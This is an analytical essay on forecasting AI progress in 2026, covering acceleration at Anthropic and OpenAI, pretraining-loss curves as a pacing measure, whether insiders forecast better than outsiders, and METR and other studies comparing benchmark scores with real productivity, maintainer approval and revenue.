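METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI's help with research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, an estimate it called subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that AI had made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

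In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not do the same until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic was then getting the benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

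This argument fits the lower figure for all developers, and outsiders can check it against public scores. It does not rule out METR's account, since reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it. If Anthropic was catching up on a method, its faster pace should hold for a while or fade as the method matures. But if AI is speeding up AI research, the pace should keep rising, and a straight line through the latest scores will give dates that are too late.

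*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether the jump at Mythos Preview occurred simply because the model was larger than its predecessors, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. It also notes that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks than for the tests Epoch AI runs, which would inflate the jump.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI, by contrast, published a curve of its pretraining loss on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by this loss, also called *log-perplexity*. He proposes that developers use it, with other measures, to set common limits on new models until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

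The loss can keep improving after benchmark scores saturate, because a model can go on assigning a little more probability to the correct next token long after it has answered every question on a test. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Because the loss is the average of −ln q, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) rose from 40% to 47%.

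In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined line segments to the loss curve, which covers 13 models that OpenAI measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

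Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling 0.07 from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at 0.156 a year, but more than three years at 0.022 a year. A forecaster who noticed the bend would therefore give a very different date from one who drew a single line through 2025.

Reaching that loss on schedule would not confirm the prediction about abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI matched losses to achievements after the fact, which anyone can do with a smooth curve and a list of milestones.

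### Whether the bend is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. A small sample makes each model's measured loss noisier, although comparing all the models on the same text removes some of that noise.

Mowshowitz also mentions a possible problem with the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. For example, with 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale, a substantial improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 rather than a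 slight one. Because the change came in 2024, such an error could not create a bend in 2026, but it could exaggerate the bend by making the years before it look too flat.

Another objection is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers have been training recent models on more of it. Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measuring the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and switching between them did not change the main result. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's training data may vary more between models than the open models' data does.

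The bend could also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was releasing a backlog of research, the average over the whole period may be a better guide to the next few years than the slope since February. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation among its hypotheses, but does not claim to have proved it.

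Other measures only partly support the bend in OpenAI's curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the fit. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break when OpenAI's curve does. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes.

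The mismatch with the indices could arise because falling loss supplied only a small share of OpenAI's earlier gains in ability. If that share was a tenth, making loss fall seven times as fast would raise the overall pace by 60%, which is hard to see in a few months of noisy scores. If it was half, the overall pace would have quadrupled, and the indices should have shown it. The flat curve before 2026 makes the smaller share more plausible.

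### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the models Kaplan used as examples.

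| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so ranking the models by loss would have put them in the wrong order. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

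Using data on open-weight models, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained. A forecaster who tracked only loss would therefore have missed about half the progress. The share may differ at the leading laboratories, and it would probably change if they agreed to limit loss and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

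That incentive could also make the measure less reliable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. People would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones. No limit applied when the curves of 2026 were published, so outsiders have less reason to distrust them than they would have with a curve from a company close to its limit.

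### Whether insiders forecast better

Insiders have a clear advantage on questions about the near future. If a question closes in three months and the release lag is four months, the model whose score will determine the answer may already exist. One Hypermind participant had early knowledge of GPT-4's MMLU result. If that person had chosen to forecast, anyone betting against them would have been estimating a number the participant already knew.

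Seeing unpublished models helps less with longer-range forecasts. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours takes about 15 months if horizons double every 131 days and 22 months if they double every 196 days. That seven-month difference is longer than a four-month head start, and seeing the next model early only partly settles which pace is right. Employees also see only their own company's models, so a rival's model can surprise them too.

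Recent estimates of the speedup support the insiders' view. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then estimated a speedup of about 2 times, which was closer to Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5, published six weeks earlier, than to Greenblatt's. However, METR based its estimate on Anthropic's data, so it is not independent evidence that Anthropic was right.

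Insiders do worse when they judge their own productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, although the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, since an experiment that takes minutes to program may still wait days for computing power. But the polls are a poor basis for predicting when better models will arrive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

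In May, METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion about risk but thought the survey provided little evidence for it.

Executives can also be too optimistic in public. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, which uses AI for programming far more than most companies do. Amodei knew about unreleased models, but his forecast depended on how quickly people would adopt them, and insiders have no special knowledge of that. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares by the time it published the later figures, which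 gave it a reason to present its progress favorably.

To compare employees' forecasts fairly with outsiders', researchers would need to ask both groups the same dated questions, record their answers, and score them after the results are public. Companies already make some of the necessary forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw at Anthropic, which includes predictions of a future model's metrics. If Anthropic published those predictions after releasing the model, outsiders could check their accuracy.

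### What laboratories could disclose

The least burdensome useful disclosure would be the date on which each model became available to employees. Forecasters could then measure the release lag and correct the slope of the public trend. A company could publish the date when it releases the model, since competitors would learn little from it by then. For models that it shelved, it could publish the date and a few scores some months later. Outsiders still would not see the current internal frontier, but they could tell whether a bend in the public scores came from research or from release decisions.

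Companies could also publish numbers where they now publish only general conclusions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but still less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than a doubling" could mean 1.97 or 1.1, which would lead to very different forecasts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

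Loss curves would be more useful if outsiders could compare them. Each company now measures loss with its own code on its own text, so only the slopes are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organization could fairly easily build one data set for all the leading companies, with auditors to check for manipulation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. Outsiders currently estimate this compute badly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that people generally overestimate it, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

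No single measure would be enough, given what loss leaves out. Anthropic proposes to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also proposes to share data with OpenAI and others. Overall capability matters most for forecasting benchmark scores, especially if the companies include internal models and report independent test results.

Laboratories also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and McCandlish argues that the details METR had to leave out could show other laboratories how to go faster. These are stronger reasons to hide methods than to hide scores and dates. Knowing that a model existed in August and what it scored would help a forecaster, but it would not let a competitor copy the training technique.

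## Studies of whether scores predict useful work

Even an exact forecast of a model's benchmark score doesn't show how much useful work the model will do. Several studies have compared scores with practical results, and their findings differ on whether models are more or less useful than their scores suggest.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Between February and June, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether such models made programmers faster. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. They earned $150 an hour and recorded how long each task took.

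The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. In a February update, METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so it may have been slight, but the 20% saving the developers believed they had made is far outside that range.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented these results as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls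 the data unreliable.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. A few such omissions can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours without AI and 6% less with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI saves about 50% of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer holds back the tenth, the study would measure a saving of only 6%.

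That example may overstate AI's benefit, since the developer might never have attempted the 20-hour task without it. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resembled this second group, the true gain would still be modest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up. The interviews and the pattern of refusals make that likely, but they do not show how large the speedup is.

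Asking people directly is easier but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the stronger model made people 1.8 times as fast on this task. But nobody worked without AI, and a script's running time is as easy to measure as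 a benchmark score, so the pilot provides little evidence about messier work.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

The *maintainers* of an open-source project decide which code changes to accept, and they care about more than whether the code runs. METR (2025) reported in August that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of issues. METR's researchers read some of the changes and found none good enough to accept without further work.

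These were large jobs, and METR's staff did the judging. For a larger study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

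Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between benchmark scores and approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some did not fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. A model could probably correct many of the faults in writing and standards if someone pointed them out. Human developers usually get to revise their work after feedback, but the models had only one attempt, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of doing better.

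The results also show that benchmark scores can mislead about when useful progress happens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's changes than of 3.7 Sonnet's. Many of the additional changes that passed were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on only three more problems than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. A maintainer would therefore have noticed little improvement until Sonnet 4.5, even though the score rose more with Opus 4.

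If the gap between scores and approval rates were constant, a forecaster could subtract it. METR estimates that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, which would widen the gap, but the standard error is 5.5 points. With only the record-setting models, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too imprecise to show a trend in either direction. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

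### Tasks that need judgment

A maintainer's decision is still fairly clear-cut compared with much research. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

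A count of zero useful designs would be more informative with a human comparison. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes they saw, and METR's staff might reject many human designs too. Newer models also show signs of improvement. METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet that bar and still not be worth using.

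The same weakness had appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A benchmark would not reveal this, because its creators have already chosen the measure of success.

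Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate here, because "borderline above the bar" is not a numerical score and a different panel might set the bar elsewhere. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Success on a laboratory's own work

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete real research tasks that employees give them. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows are rough time-horizon estimates, made by treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and drawing a line through their log-odds, as METR does.

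| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR estimated with its suite for the best models in May, but it doubled in about five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, and it is the less reliable estimate because it is well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI's employees may also have learned what to delegate, which would raise success rates even if the models stayed the same.

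*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the critics' case from data like these. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. However, the benchmark horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly.

Impossible tasks could account for some of that ratio. If 15% of the tasks employees delegate are so badly specified that no model could complete them, a model must complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, this alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. That would still leave a factor of about eight of Naam's 33 unexplained.

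Average success rates also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI figures that run to July, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

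### Revenue that forecasters underestimated

Participants in AI Digest's survey made median forecasts for 2025 that were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they greatly underestimated revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of the year. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Customers paid much more for AI than these forecasters expected, which suggests that benchmark scores do not always exaggerate its usefulness.

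An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey gave participants a revenue total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the updated starting figure. That is still well short of the result, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

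Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It rises when more people try a product, and companies may pay for tools that don't save them time, as the developers in METR's first trial would have done. The survey's participants also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Still, most participants expected rapid progress, and they underestimated revenue one year ahead by nearly half. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was impressive only on tests.

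Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that would take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. However, the estimates of human time came from AI models, and large changes are not necessarily valuable.

### Whether pay tracks difficulty

Freelance jobs link tests to paid work more directly, because each has a price. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark from real freelance programming jobs. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and that the reason is unclear. More expensive jobs usually take longer, so models might be expected to fail at them more often.

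A model that completes more jobs at every price will earn more, so models' scores could correlate strongly with their earnings even if a job's price is unrelated to its difficulty. But in that case, price is no basis for forecasting that AI will take over $100 jobs first and $1,000 jobs a few years later. Forecasts for one field may also be wrong for another. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for its software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images, so a good forecast for programming could be far too optimistic for office work on a screen.

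### Why scores can mislead in both directions

Benchmarks overstate models' usefulness largely because they are built from tasks that are easy to test. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes typical benchmark tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so models improve fastest at the work that benchmarks measure best. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose tasks have quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

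Scores understate usefulness when people find uses that no test covers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI employees use human-run support less because agents now do some of the troubleshooting that used to go to internal support teams, a change no benchmark score would have predicted. Developers in METR's second trial also said they had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit AI's strengths, and a test with fixed tasks cannot measure the value of that change.

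A model that usually fails can also be worth paying for if its mistakes are quick to catch. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. Delegating the task avoids 83 minutes of work on average. If giving the instructions and checking the result takes 20 minutes, the person saves about an hour, but if it takes 90 minutes, the person loses seven minutes. The success rate is the same in both cases, and benchmarks do not measure how long the checking takes.
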